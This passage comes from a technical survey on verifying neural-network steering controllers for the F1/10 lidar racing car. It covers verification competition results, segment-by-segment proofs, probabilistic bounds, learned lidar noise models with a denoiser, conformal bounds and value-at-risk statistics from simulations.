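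Neither of those papers contains an NNV proof of the lidar hallway, nor does the original description of the tool or the latest one. The latest, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), extends the tool to video classifiers, graph-shaped networks and questions of fairness, and none of its experiments involves a car with lidar. Vanderbilt did work with F1/10 cars in Patrick Musau's 2022 dissertation, but that work computed short-term reachable sets while the car was driving instead of proving a lidar controller safe beforehand.

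### The proposal to make the car a competition problem

A shared competition would have been a fairer test than comparisons run by one tool's developers. ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for verification tools, with a category for systems controlled by neural networks. The forum user ttj proposed the F1/10 car for this category in 2020.

Another user, stanleybak, asked what other teams would need to take part. Besides a plant without switching, the requests were for controllers with ReLU neurons, networks in the common ONNX format, and a sample run with numbers at every step so that teams could check their own version of the model. Ivanov offered to train ReLU controllers and pointed to a script that produced sample runs. There was no ONNX converter, but Ivanov offered to write a converter for another format if needed.

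Several tools worked best with ReLU, but Verisig accepted only smooth neurons, so the competition would have needed two sets of controllers to meet the ReLU request and still include Verisig.

In the end ttj suggested leaving the car out that year, mainly because of the work needed to convert the model for other tools. ttj thought it "unlikely anyone except for Verisig would be able to analyze it", but said it might be a good candidate later.

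### The tools in 2025 and 2026

The car is still not among the competition's problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the 2025 and 2026 rounds both reused the 12 problems from 2024. Verisig took part in neither round. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026, although its team entered *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which is for networks on their own.

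The organizers don't rank the tools. Many of the 12 problems come in several versions, and counting the versions that each tool either proved or disproved gives a rough picture:

| Tool | Sets used for the network | Sets used for the plant | Versions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | CORA's own methods | 21 |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models, from Flow\* | 21 |
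| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | 15 |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals and polytopes | 6 |
| NNV (2025) | star sets | CORA | 15 |

By this count CORA and CROWN-Reach lead, though CORA settled one of its 21 versions only for a smaller starting set. Neither is better on every problem. CORA verified a quadrotor controller in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour, but CROWN-Reach verified a double-pendulum controller that CORA couldn't settle.

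The count is unfair to immrax, which assumes that the network adjusts its output continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, it found a violation in the single-pendulum problem, which the other tools had verified. The car's controllers steer only ten times a second, so a proof for continuous steering would not apply to them.

The results leave open whether any of these tools could handle the car. Sasaki and colleagues describe the competition's networks as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons, and the car's 64-neuron controllers are well below that. But no controller in the competition has more than 12 inputs, and those inputs are all the plant's state or simple quantities derived from it, such as the distance to the car ahead, whereas the formula for a lidar reading changes depending on what the ray hits.

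The closest example of such switching is an aircraft collision-avoidance problem in which the controller switches among nine networks. CORA and JuliaReach don't support such problems directly, so their developers wrote special programs for it. CROWN-Reach may be the easiest to adapt to the car, since it uses Flow\*, as Verisig does.

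## Proofs for longer tracks built from single turns

Faster tools reduce the time needed to verify one turn, but they don't extend the proof to the next. The 2020 proofs end after seven seconds of driving, partway down the second hallway. Running the same computation for longer soon fails because the outline around the reachable states keeps growing and the paths keep splitting. Even if it succeeded, it would cover only one track. At the end of their 2020 paper, Ivanov and colleagues suggested addressing this by using the repetitive structure of the hallways and assume-guarantee reasoning.

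### Reusing one proof for every hallway

An assume-guarantee contract consists of two conditions, an assumption and a guarantee. *ScenicProver* (2025), which describes a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee. A run that violates the assumption therefore satisfies the contract whether or not the guarantee holds.

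For example, suppose a hallway has one line painted across the floor before a corner and another after it. A proof shows that every car crossing the first line within 10 cm of the middle gets round the corner safely and crosses the second line within 8 cm of the middle. If the track then repeats the same stretch, every car starts each repeat within the 10 cm that the proof assumes, so the same proof covers every later corner. If the proof guaranteed only 12 cm at the second line, it would not cover the next corner, because a car could arrive 11 cm off the middle, outside the assumed range.

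The car's heading and speed have to match at the lines too. The proof must also show that the car reaches the second line, because a car that stops halfway would avoid the walls without completing the turn.

Computer scientists have long proved programs correct piece by piece in this way, and roboticists have used the idea on hardware. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* describes a robot that bats a ball past an obstacle and brings it to rest on its paddle. Its designers chained several controllers so that the ball stays in a safe region and reaches the goal.

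In 2021 Ivanov and colleagues, a team that shared two members with the 2020 one, worked this out for the racing car. They gave each kind of track segment an entry region and an exit region, each a box of positions, headings and speeds. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Every permitted starting state lies in an entry region.
- From every state in an entry region, the car safely reaches that segment's exit region, and doesn't leave the segment anywhere else first.
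- Every state in an exit region is at the end of the segment.
- Every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

If all four conditions hold, the modelled car never gets too close to a wall and keeps completing segments forever. Nearly all the work is in verifying the second condition, which the team did with Verisig. The fourth, the joining condition, only requires checking that one box fits inside another.

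### Five kinds of segment, two trained networks

The five segments are a straight, a 90-degree turn to either side and a sharper 120-degree turn to either side. Any segment may follow any other, so ten segments can form nearly ten million tracks. The motion equations, the constant throttle and the 21 lidar rays are the same as in 2020.

The team trained only two steering networks, for the two right turns. For a left turn, the controller mirrors the scan, feeds it to the right-turn network and reverses the steering angle. The 90-degree network also drives the straights. (The main text gives these networks 64 neurons per hidden layer, an appendix 32.)

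The reward also had to change, because where the car ends up in the second hallway now matters a great deal and the 2020 reward didn't depend on it. The new reward penalises distance from the middle of the hallway. The team still needed three or four attempts with different rewards to get a controller they could verify.

For comparison, they trained single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer to drive one whole track. None completed a lap. They concede that a larger network or a better reward might have worked.

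### Recognising the segment from lidar

Six more small networks work out which segment the car is in from the scan alone. Five are exit detectors, one for each kind of segment, and the sixth classifies the new segment. At each scan, the controller runs the exit detector for its current estimate of the segment. If the detector reports no exit, the estimate stays the same. Otherwise the sixth network classifies the segment again. This can correct a wrong estimate, because the exit detector for the wrong segment should report an exit at the next scan.

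Some recognition mistakes are unavoidable because the start of a 90-degree turn looks like a straight hallway. The turn's published coordinates put its inner corner 5 m beyond the entry line, just outside lidar range. The proof therefore covers the steering networks and the six recognition networks together, including cases where the recognition networks misidentify the track segment. Confusing a straight with a 90-degree right turn doesn't affect the steering at that moment, because the same network drives both.

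In the same coordinates, the exit line is 6.5 m past the corner. Two successive right turns are therefore at least 11.5 m apart, so "any sequence of segments" doesn't include a tight chicane. The long run after each corner gives the network room to bring the car back to the middle.

### A narrow entry region and an expensive proof

The team found the boxes with a program that started a simulated car at random points in a candidate box, recorded where it came out, and enlarged the boxes until they were consistent with every run. The resulting entry region is 8 cm wide, compared with 20 cm for the 2020 starting range, and extends from the middle of the hallway to 8 cm right of it. It allows only one speed, 2.4 metres per second, and headings within about a third of a degree.

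The box is also 24 cm long, because the car scans only ten times a second and may be up to 24 cm past the entry line when it first scans the new segment. That length is what makes the proof expensive. The team cut a slightly enlarged box into 5 mm squares, which gave 1,000 slices for each turn:

| Segment | Slices | Average time per slice | Average paths per slice | Total core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
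| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.8 h | 8.2 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.1 h | 6.8 | 7,080 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.2 h | 12.2 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.4 h | 14.6 | 11,410 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 0.9 h | 1.4 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 h | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The total is about 36,500 core-hours, or 19 days on the team's 80-core machine with every core busy. The most compute-intensive single-turn proof of 2020 took 465 core-hours. When the team made the simplifying assumption that the car always scans exactly on the entry line, 20 slices per turn were enough, and all four turns together took about 210 core-hours. The team had to verify left and right turns separately because the steering is mirrored but the recognition networks aren't.

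Straights took little computation because the proof uses induction. Far from any corner, the scan doesn't depend on how far along the hallway the car is. The team showed that the car first settles into a small set of sideways positions and headings, and that from there it keeps returning to the same set while moving forward. One short computation therefore covers a straight of any length above a minimum. The proof allows the car to leave the set briefly, because a car at the edge that points slightly outwards leaves at once and comes back a few scans later.

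Lidar accounts for much of the computation needed for verification. In a variant where smaller networks receive the car's exact position, its heading and the correct track segment, the entry region is 30 cm wide and verifying a 90-degree turn takes under two core-hours.

The 2021 proof guarantees only that the car's centre stays at least 0.15 m from the walls, half the 2020 margin. The front of the real car is further than that from its centre, so the car could satisfy the property even after its front has hit the wall. The team reports simulations of the finished controller on several tracks, but no runs on a physical car.

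### A probability instead of a certainty

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, also divide the track into segments, but they calculate how likely the car is to fail on a given track instead of trying to follow every path the car could take.

Their car moves on a grid and faces one of eight directions, 45 degrees apart. At each step it turns by 45 degrees or not at all, then moves one square. There are three scenarios: straight, left turn and right turn. The car fails if it hits a wall or needs more than 30 steps for a segment. An oracle that is always right identifies the car's current segment for the controller.

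The neural network in this system reads a simulated scan of 21 lidar rays and estimates the car's state on the grid, and a conventional controller uses that estimate to steer. The controller completes every segment safely if the estimates are perfect and the car starts out facing straight ahead. Failures therefore come from wrong estimates or from starting at an angle.

To measure the errors, Watson and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 simulated scans for each state in each segment, then tested it on a separate set made the same way. They counted how often each true state led to each estimate, and these frequencies replace both the lidar and the network in the model. The size of the network hardly matters because the method runs the network without analysing it.

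The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. For each segment they compute a matrix A, which gives the probability of leaving in each state for each entry state, and a vector b, which gives the probability of failing from each entry state. The failure probabilities over two consecutive segments are b₁ + A₁b₂. In their small example, a car that enters a segment in state 1 has a 60% chance of leaving in state 1, a 20% chance of leaving in state 2 and a 20% chance of failing. From state 2, the chance of failing is 10%. Over two such segments, a car that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

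These are the worst-case failure probabilities for the racing car when it has at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle and facing straight ahead, or at least a 90% chance of starting on the right:

| Track | Start in the middle | Start on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% | 0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% | 20.3% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% | 80.4% |
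| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% | 51.3% |

Watson and colleagues conclude that a designer might accept this car on a clockwise loop but should rework it before using it on an anticlockwise one. The last row is stranger, because the starting position makes almost no difference. A car that starts in the middle is more likely to fail on this track than on four left turns, while a car that starts on the right is less likely to. Probably the right turn leaves the car in a position that suits another right turn but not a left one, and the straights don't correct it, so the chance of failure depends on how the turns are joined.

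They prove a general rule for tracks of unknown length and segment order. Suppose a condition on the distribution of the car's states holds before a segment and again after it (among the cars that haven't failed), and the chance of failing in any one segment is at most ε. Then the chance of failing somewhere in k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For straights alone, they found such a condition with ε = 0, so the modelled car can drive along straights indefinitely without failing. With right turns included, the smallest ε their search found was 0.13, which gives a bound of 43% after four segments and 75% after ten. With left turns as well, ε rises to 0.74 and the bound reaches 93% after two segments, too high to be useful as a safety guarantee.

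The exact figure of 6.9% for four right turns suggests that the bound is loose. The exact figures are only as accurate as the grid, and Watson and colleagues advise taking them "with a grain of salt". The model draws a new error at every step, and that error depends only on the current square, heading and segment. A real network may misread similar scans in the same way several times in a row, which could make failures more or less likely than the model predicts.

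### What each method gives up for length

| | Ivanov and colleagues (2021) | Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at each joint | a box 8 cm wide, a third of a degree of heading, one speed | a condition on the probabilities of the grid states |
| Motion | continuous, bicycle model | one square per step, 45-degree turns |
| Recognising the segment | six networks, errors included in the proof | a perfect oracle |
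| Result | safe on the model for any number of segments | a probability of failure, whose general bound usually rises with length |
| Computation | about 36,500 core-hours | about 6 minutes on one laptop core |

The 2021 proof is a much stronger result about this car. It keeps the motion model and the lidar formulas, but it covers only a tiny entry region and requires a very long computation. The 2025 method is better suited to finding which segments need work. It models the car as moving in 45-degree jerks, which a real F1/10 car doesn't do, so its percentages shouldn't be read as crash rates for that car.

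### The joints on a real car

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of control and verification research, treats assumptions as linking a model to a physical system by specifying when a guarantee proved on the model carries over. Both methods add such an assumption wherever two segments meet. In the single-turn proof, the starting condition has to hold only once, and a person can place the car carefully to meet it. On a longer track, the car has to meet the condition again after every segment, at full speed and with nobody to adjust it.

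The 2021 entry region leaves very little room for error. If the front wheels point two-thirds of a degree away from the commanded angle, the car turns through the whole permitted range of headings between two scans. The omitted slip angle alone can shift the car by about 0.3 m over an uncorrected quarter turn, nearly four times the width of the region. The network has 6.5 m of hallway to correct such errors, but it must rely on imperfect lidar readings.

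A car that misses the box may well drive on safely, but the proof no longer covers it, and will cover it again only if the car meets the condition at a later joint. If a real car met the condition at 99% of joints, independently each time, it would get through 50 joints without a miss in only about 60% of runs.

One run isn't enough to check the 2025 method's condition, which concerns how often the car arrives in each state. Someone would have to drive many laps and record the car's true position and heading at every joint.

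## A proof that includes reflected lidar rays

The Verisig proofs of 2020 and 2021 assume that every lidar ray returns to the sensor, which was false on the real car. In December 2023, five researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the University of Pennsylvania, including Ivanov and Pappas from the 2020 team, added missing rays to the model. They proved that one of the old controllers was safe in this model when a second network repairs each scan before it reaches the controller. Their paper is *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*.

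### An ideal sensor plus a noise model

The 2023 team modeled the sensor in two parts. A canonical model gives the scan that a perfect lidar would return at a given position and heading. For the car, this model is the four-wall formula from 2020. A noise model then turns the ideal scan into the one the real lidar would return at that position and heading.

The formula needs no training data, so the team had to learn only the noise from recordings. For another hallway with the same dimensions but different surfaces, the team could keep the formula and change only the noise model. Verisig also handles smaller networks more easily than a single large network that imitates the whole sensor.

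The team distinguishes benign noise from adversarial noise, a term borrowed from research on fooling image classifiers, although no one is attacking the car here. Benign noise can be large, but it changes slowly as the car moves. For example, dimming the lights alters every pixel of a camera image, but in much the same way from one position to the next. Adversarial noise changes abruptly, as when a ray vanishes because the car turns by one more degree. The printed definition of benign noise is looser. It requires only that, for any given distance between two positions, there is some limit on how much the noise can differ. The lidar's 5 m cap provides such a limit even for missing rays.

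For benign noise, the team trained generative networks, which output the noisy measurement itself. They tested the networks on a version of the hill-climbing exercise Mountain Car in which the controller sees a camera image instead of the car's position. When they replaced the simulator's blurred images with generated ones, the estimated position shifted by at most 5% of the track, and they used Verisig to prove that the car still reached the top.

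### Why a generative network handles missing rays badly

Suppose a metal door frame deflects a ray that should read 1.06 m. As the real car rolls past, the reading jumps from 1.06 to 5 m. A generative network can't reproduce that jump, because its output varies continuously with its input. It has to pass through the values in between, so at some positions it produces readings, such as 3 m, that the real lidar would never return there. The proof would have to cover the steering for all of these readings. More training can narrow the strip of floor where this happens, but only by making the network steeper, which makes the computed outline grow faster.

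The team therefore trained a classifier to predict whether each of the 21 rays goes missing at the car's current position and heading. The model sets the rays predicted to go missing to the maximum range of 5 m and keeps the formula's values for the rest.

The classifier is also a continuous network, but only its yes-or-no output affects the scan. When a set of positions could produce either output, Verisig follows the two cases separately, as it does when a ray might hit either of two walls. This eliminates the invented readings but gives Verisig more paths to follow.

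### One scan, step by step

Imagine a lidar with only five rays on a car in the middle of the 1.5 m hallway, facing straight ahead and far from the corner. A metal panel deflects the ray that points 45 degrees to the right. All distances are in metres:

| Ray | Ideal scan | Recorded scan | Difference | Label | Modelled scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.02 | returns | 0.75 |
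| 45° right | 1.06 | 5.00 | 3.94 | missing | 5.00 |
| straight ahead | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | returns | 5.00 |
| 45° left | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.03 | returns | 1.06 |
| 90° left | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.01 | returns | 0.75 |

The team labelled a ray as missing if its recorded length differed from the ideal length by more than a threshold, which they chose to make the modelled scans fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. They then trained the classifier to predict these labels from the ideal scan and the car's position and heading, without using the recorded scan.

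The modelled scan reproduces the missing ray but not the errors of 1 to 3 cm, so the new proof still treats every returning ray as exact. The labels may also be wrong near the corner, where a one-degree error in the car's estimated heading can change the ideal reading by more than a metre. The procedure would then label a good ray as missing.

### Judging the noise model by the steering

The team used data from 115 recorded runs, about ten for each of the 12 controllers from 2020. The crash rates in these runs match those from the unmodified hallway. The team used its particle-filter estimates for the car's positions.

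The researchers trained five classifiers of different sizes. Because most rays return, they weighted errors on missing rays four times as heavily as errors on returning rays. They trained on all 115 runs because they considered that too few to set any aside for testing.

To measure how good a noise model was, the team gave the recorded scan and the modelled scan to the same controller and compared the two steering angles. Comparing the modelled and recorded distances directly can mislead. If the model in the example marked the ray at 90 degrees right as missing instead of its neighbour, two readings would be off by about 4 m each, yet the car might steer almost the same way. In other cases, one wrong ray can change the steering a great deal.

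| Classifier's hidden layers | Scans with every ray marked correctly | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 61% | 3,700 |
| 4 × 100 | 77% | 2,312 |
| 5 × 100 | 87% | 1,485 |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 774 |
| 6 × 200 | 100% | 594 |

The paper gives no unit for the steering error, so the figures are useful only for comparing the classifiers. Even the largest classifier, which marks every ray correctly, leaves an error of 594, probably from the small distance errors that the model omits. This 594 is 40% of the error of the 5 × 100 classifier, which the team later used in the proof. The steering error was small on average, but in some runs it briefly reached 30 degrees, the difference between full left and full right.

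The team also put the noise model into the simulator and counted crashes, without any repair of the scans. This comes closer to an independent test, because the simulated cars stray from the recorded positions. For four of the controllers, the results can be set beside those of the 2020 simulations, in which Ivanov and colleagues simply dropped five rays at random around the turn. The figures are percentages of safe runs:

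| Controller | Real car | Five random missing rays (2020) | Learned noise model, 5 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0% | 24% | 16% |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 40% | 51% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 90% | 83% | 95% |

The 2023 team describes the real and simulated crash counts as "very close". Over all 12 controllers, the simulated and real percentages differ by about 15 points on average. Some of that is chance, since each controller had only about ten real runs. But chance doesn't explain the gap for the second controller in the table. If it were safe 88% of the time, it would have four or fewer safe runs in only about one of every 2,500 sets of ten. This controller appears in the paper's appendix but not among the four in the main text.

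For these four controllers, the crude pattern from 2020 was closer to reality than the learned model, with an average gap of 14 points compared with 24. Across the five classifier sizes, the share of correctly marked scans rises from 61% to 100%, but the average gap over the 12 controllers stays at 14 or 15 points, so fitting the recordings more closely evidently didn't make the simulated crashes more realistic.

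### A denoiser in front of the controller

In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a controller that could handle missing rays. The 2023 team kept the old controllers unchanged and put another network, the denoiser, in front of them. It takes the 21 readings of a noisy scan and returns 21 repaired ones. It has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. The team trained it on pairs of scans, with the recorded scan as the input and the ideal scan for the same estimated position as the target.

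The denoiser receives only one scan at a time, without the car's position, which wouldn't be available on the real car. It has to identify a missing ray from the other readings, which is possible in the five-ray example. A ray at 45 degrees right can also read far more than 1.06 m because the car has reached the corner, but then it would hit the far wall after at most 3.2 m, and the ray straight ahead would read less than 2.25 m. So a scan that reads 5 m both straight ahead and at 45 degrees right doesn't fit any position on the midline with the car facing straight ahead. Fewer such clues remain when more rays are missing at once.

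In the proof, each round of the control loop now runs through the four-wall formula, the noise model, the denoiser and the controller in turn. On a real car, the lidar would replace the formula and the noise model. The paper's evidence that the denoiser works is the proof itself, since it gives no error figures for the denoiser alone and no crash rates with the denoiser switched on.

### The property and the cost

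The team used the second 64-neuron TD3 controller and the 5 × 100 noise model. The car starts 9 m from the front wall, somewhere in a 0.2 m wide interval in the middle of the hallway, with a heading of exactly zero. Verisig proved two things about it:

- It doesn't crash at any of the 70 scans.
- At the 70th scan it is at least 2.5 m from the line of the first hallway's left wall, which puts it at least 1 m past the inner corner.

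The second condition ensures that the car has made the turn. The team chose this point because the recordings end near it and they consider the noise model unreliable beyond it. The modelled car should get there in under five seconds, so the property, read literally, also covers about two seconds of driving in a part of the hallway with little training data.

This controller was also an easy case. It had been safe in nine of its ten real runs in the unmodified hallway, and in 92% of simulated runs with the noise model and no denoiser. The denoiser only had to prevent crashes in the other 8% of simulated runs. A proof for one of the controllers that crashed every time would have been much stronger evidence of what a denoiser can do.

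Even so, the computation was enormous. The team cut the starting interval into slices of 0.000025 m, or 0.025 mm, which is thinner than a human hair. That makes 8,000 slices. When a slice took more than 24 hours, they stopped it and divided it further, in some cases down to a thousandth of a millimetre, and they ended up with 8,236. The 2020 proof for the same controller gives a sense of the increase:

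| | 2020, ideal lidar | 2023, with missing rays |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | 40 | 8,236 |
| Average time per slice | 8,094 s | 10,733 s |
| Networks' share of the time | 11% | 42% |
| Average paths per slice | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Total core-hours | 90 | about 24,600 |

The total for 2023 assumes one core per slice and leaves out the attempts the team stopped. The machines and versions of Verisig differed, so the ratio of about 270 is only a rough guide. Nearly all the increase comes from the larger number of slices, since the time per slice rose by only a third. The slices had to be thin because the classifier adds up to 21 yes-or-no decisions to every scan, and a wide slice would leave many of them undecided. Even at 0.025 mm, the average slice split into about seven paths.

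### What the proof depends on

The 2023 proof assumes that rays go missing exactly where the classifier marks them. This is more accurate than assuming that no rays go missing, but the chosen classifier gets at least one ray wrong in 13% of the scans it was trained on. Larger classifiers did better, but 5 × 100 was apparently the largest size that Verisig could handle.

The noise model also gives only one fault pattern for each position and heading. If a ray comes back on one run and goes missing at the same spot on the next, the model can represent only one of the two. The theorem therefore shows that the car tolerates one map of faults, fitted to one hallway, and not that it tolerates missing rays in general, such as any five at a time. For a hallway with different surfaces, someone would have to record new runs, retrain the noise model and the denoiser, and repeat the proof.

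The team suggested a way to account for the noise model's errors. The steering comparison could yield a statistical bound, for instance that with 99% confidence the modelled and real steering angles differ by less than some amount in 95% of cases. The proof could then allow for a difference of that size. They left this to later work, which would require runs that the classifier hadn't seen in training. A bound wide enough to cover errors of 30 degrees would be useless.

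### Bounding the error instead of modelling the sensor

Ivanov's group has since obtained a statistical bound in a different way. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) drop the sensor model from the proof. They assume that a network estimates something simple from each measurement, such as the car's distance from its ideal path, and they use conformal prediction to bound the error of that estimate.

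Conformal prediction uses the errors from earlier runs to bound the error in a new one. Researchers can record the largest error in each of 1,000 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error will be no greater than the 951st on the list, with a probability of at least 95%. Verisig can then allow for any error up to that bound, and the resulting proof holds with at least 95% probability.

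Errors are often much larger in some places than in others, so a single bound would be needlessly loose where they are small. Waite and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and give each its own bound. The regions share the 5% risk, so adding more doesn't always help. With nine regions and equal shares, each bound must hold with 99.4% probability, and with 1,000 runs, each region's bound is the fifth-largest error in that region.

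They tested this only on Mountain Car. In December 2025, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* extended it to a simulation of the racing car with 21 lidar rays. The controller, which is not one of the 2020 networks, uses a network and a particle filter to estimate how far the car is from a reference path, and a fixed rule then steers fully left or fully right. Of 4,000 simulated five-second runs, the group used 1,000 to choose the regions, another 1,000 to set the bounds and the remaining 2,000 to test them.

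The best result guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the car stays at least 21.1 cm from the walls. An older method, which sets a separate bound for each time step instead of each region, gave 20.0 cm. Using regions made the computed sets about a fifth smaller on Mountain Car but only half a percent smaller on the racing car, so where the errors occur seems to matter much less for the racing car than the group had hoped.

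The tool's method of limiting the number of paths may prove more useful. When there are more paths than a chosen maximum, it groups similar ones and replaces each group with a single larger set. With a maximum of 300, verification took 213 hours and gave a distance of 20.95 cm. Lowering the maximum to 50 cut the time to 74 hours and the distance only to 19.9 cm, but at 25 the distance fell to 9 cm. The 2023 proof had to use extremely thin slices to limit its number of paths. Merging might have allowed wider slices, though nobody has reported trying it.

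Both 2025 papers mention reflected lidar rays as a reason for the work, but the racing-car simulation, as described, doesn't include any, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to a hallway with shiny surfaces. The method could in principle cover such a hallway, since errors caused by missing rays would enter the sorted list with the rest. The group would need many runs of the real car under the same controller, with the car's true position known throughout each run.

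The denoised controller also has no published test on the physical car. The 2023 paper lists experiments on a real platform as future work, and the two papers from 2025 report only simulations. Ivanov leads a project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that runs until May 2027 and may produce more results. According to its public description, CPS-VO's *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, the project will include demonstrations on the F1/10 car and develop methods that withstand temporary sensor faults.

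## Statistical guarantees and run-time monitoring for the same car

The proof with missing rays took about 24,600 core-hours for one controller and one fixed map of faults. Two other groups looked for evidence about the same car that would take less computation to produce. In 2022, Cleaveland and colleagues simulated the car hundreds of thousands of times and used statistics to bound how badly it does in most runs. In April 2025, Lin and colleagues presented a monitor that predicts during driving whether the car is about to get too close to a wall. For this car, both groups tested their methods only in simulation.

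### The robustness of a run

Cleaveland and colleagues score each run by its robustness, which is the car's smallest distance to a wall during the run minus the distance it has to keep. If the required distance is 0.3 m, a run with a closest approach of 0.42 m has a robustness of 0.12 m, and one with a closest approach of 0.25 m has a robustness of −0.05 m. Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, the score distinguishes a run that barely keeps the required distance from one that stays in the middle of the hallway. It also shows how much error a run can absorb, since the car in the first run would still keep its distance if every point of its path shifted by less than 0.12 m.

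Sensor noise makes the robustness vary from run to run. To describe the bad runs, the researchers flip the sign, so that a higher number means a worse run, and call the result the cost. They then use two risk measures:

- The value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below in at least 90% of runs. If it is −0.05 m, at least nine runs in ten keep 5 cm more than the required distance.
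- The conditional value-at-risk at level 0.9 is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs.

Value-at-risk doesn't measure how bad the worst runs are. If one controller barely exceeds the limit in its worst runs and another hits the wall, the two can have the same value-at-risk, but their conditional value-at-risk will differ.

### From sampled runs to a bound

Nobody knows the true value-at-risk, only the costs of the runs in the sample. Sorting 1,000 costs from best to worst and reading off the 900th gives an estimate, but the sample may have been lucky. Cleaveland and colleagues allow for this by reading off a cost further up the list. For N independent runs, the value-at-risk at level β is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no greater than the sample's value-at-risk at level β + c, where

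c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

With 1,000 runs, a level of 0.9 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), c is 0.095. The bound is therefore the cost at level 0.995, which is the 995th cost on the list and comes from the sixth-worst run. Suppose the car's closest distance to a wall in that run was 0.32 m, and the required distance is 0.3 m. The cost is −0.02 m, so with 95% confidence at least 90% of all runs under these conditions stay at least 0.32 m from the walls. If the closest distance in the sixth-worst run had been 0.25 m, the bound would be +0.05 m and wouldn't show that 90% of runs are safe, even if the 994 better runs all kept the required distance.

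The formula is this cautious because it holds for every risk level and every number of runs at once. For one risk level and a fixed number of runs, a direct calculation with the binomial distribution would allow roughly the 85th-worst run instead of the sixth-worst. The difference shrinks as the sample grows, and with 50,000 runs, c is only 0.016.

The formula needs at least 889 runs to give any bound at level 0.9 and 95% confidence, which is more than most people would do with a physical car in a hallway. Counting failures takes far fewer: if a car completes 29 independent runs without a violation, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of its runs are safe. In the 2020 experiments, each controller drove the car ten times in each version of the hallway.

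The bound on conditional value-at-risk also needs a known upper limit on the cost, since a few extreme runs can change an average a great deal. The paper defines β as the share of runs outside the bad tail, but the printed formula mistakenly uses it as the share inside, so applying the formula to the worst 10% of runs requires β = 0.1.

### Six controllers, three kinds of lidar

Cleaveland and colleagues trained six new controllers on the 2020 model of the car, with uniform random noise on each of the 21 rays. They then simulated the right turn from 2020 with three versions of the lidar:

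- the noisy lidar from training;
- a lidar with five missing rays, which the simulator picked at random at the start of each run and left out until the end;
- a lidar imitated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce scans that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The real scans came from the 2020 recordings.

Each controller drove 50,000 runs with each lidar, for a total of 900,000 runs. The table gives the 95%-confidence bounds at level 0.9, in centimetres, with value-at-risk before the slash and conditional value-at-risk after it. Negative values indicate safety.

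| Controller | Noisy lidar | Five rays missing | GAN lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: DDPG, 64 neurons | −9.1 / −8.0 | 11.1 / 15.2 | 12.2 / 16.7 |
| 2: TD3, 64 neurons | −5.9 / −4.4 | 8.4 / 12.6 | 8.5 / 12.1 |
| 3: DDPG, 128 neurons | −3.7 / −3.0 | 16.5 / 20.1 | 11.9 / 18.4 |
| 4: DDPG, 64 neurons | −9.1 / −7.9 | 2.6 / 10.6 | 10.6 / 15.2 |
| 5: TD3, 128 neurons | −6.7 / −5.6 | 4.1 / 9.5 | 8.0 / 10.6 |
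| 6: TD3, 64 neurons | −5.0 / −4.4 | 3.0 / 7.8 | 5.5 / 10.3 |

All six controllers are safe by this standard with the lidar they trained on, but none is safe with either of the other two lidars. The paper doesn't state the required distance, so a positive number means that the car may violate it too often, not necessarily that the car hits the wall.

Results with the training lidar were a poor guide to the rest. Controller 1 has the lowest value-at-risk there and the highest with the GAN, while controller 6 goes from fifth place to first. This contradicts a remark in the paper's theory section, which predicts that the controller with the lowest risk on the original model will probably do best on the real system and adds that the experiments confirm it. For the car, Cleaveland and colleagues themselves report little correlation. The support comes from their other experiment, with an underwater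 vehicle, where the ranking mostly carried over from a simple model to a detailed simulator. (They ran that simulator only 300 times per controller, too few for the value-at-risk formula to give a bound.)

The crude simulation with missing rays predicted the GAN results much better. Conditional value-at-risk ranks the six controllers in the same order with both lidars, except that controllers 2 and 4 swap places. Controller 4 has the lowest value-at-risk with missing rays, so that measure alone would have favoured it. However, its worst runs are much worse than those of controllers 5 and 6, and it drops to fourth place with the GAN. The three TD3 controllers take the first three places with the GAN, which fits the real runs of 2020, where TD3 coped far better with reflective surfaces.

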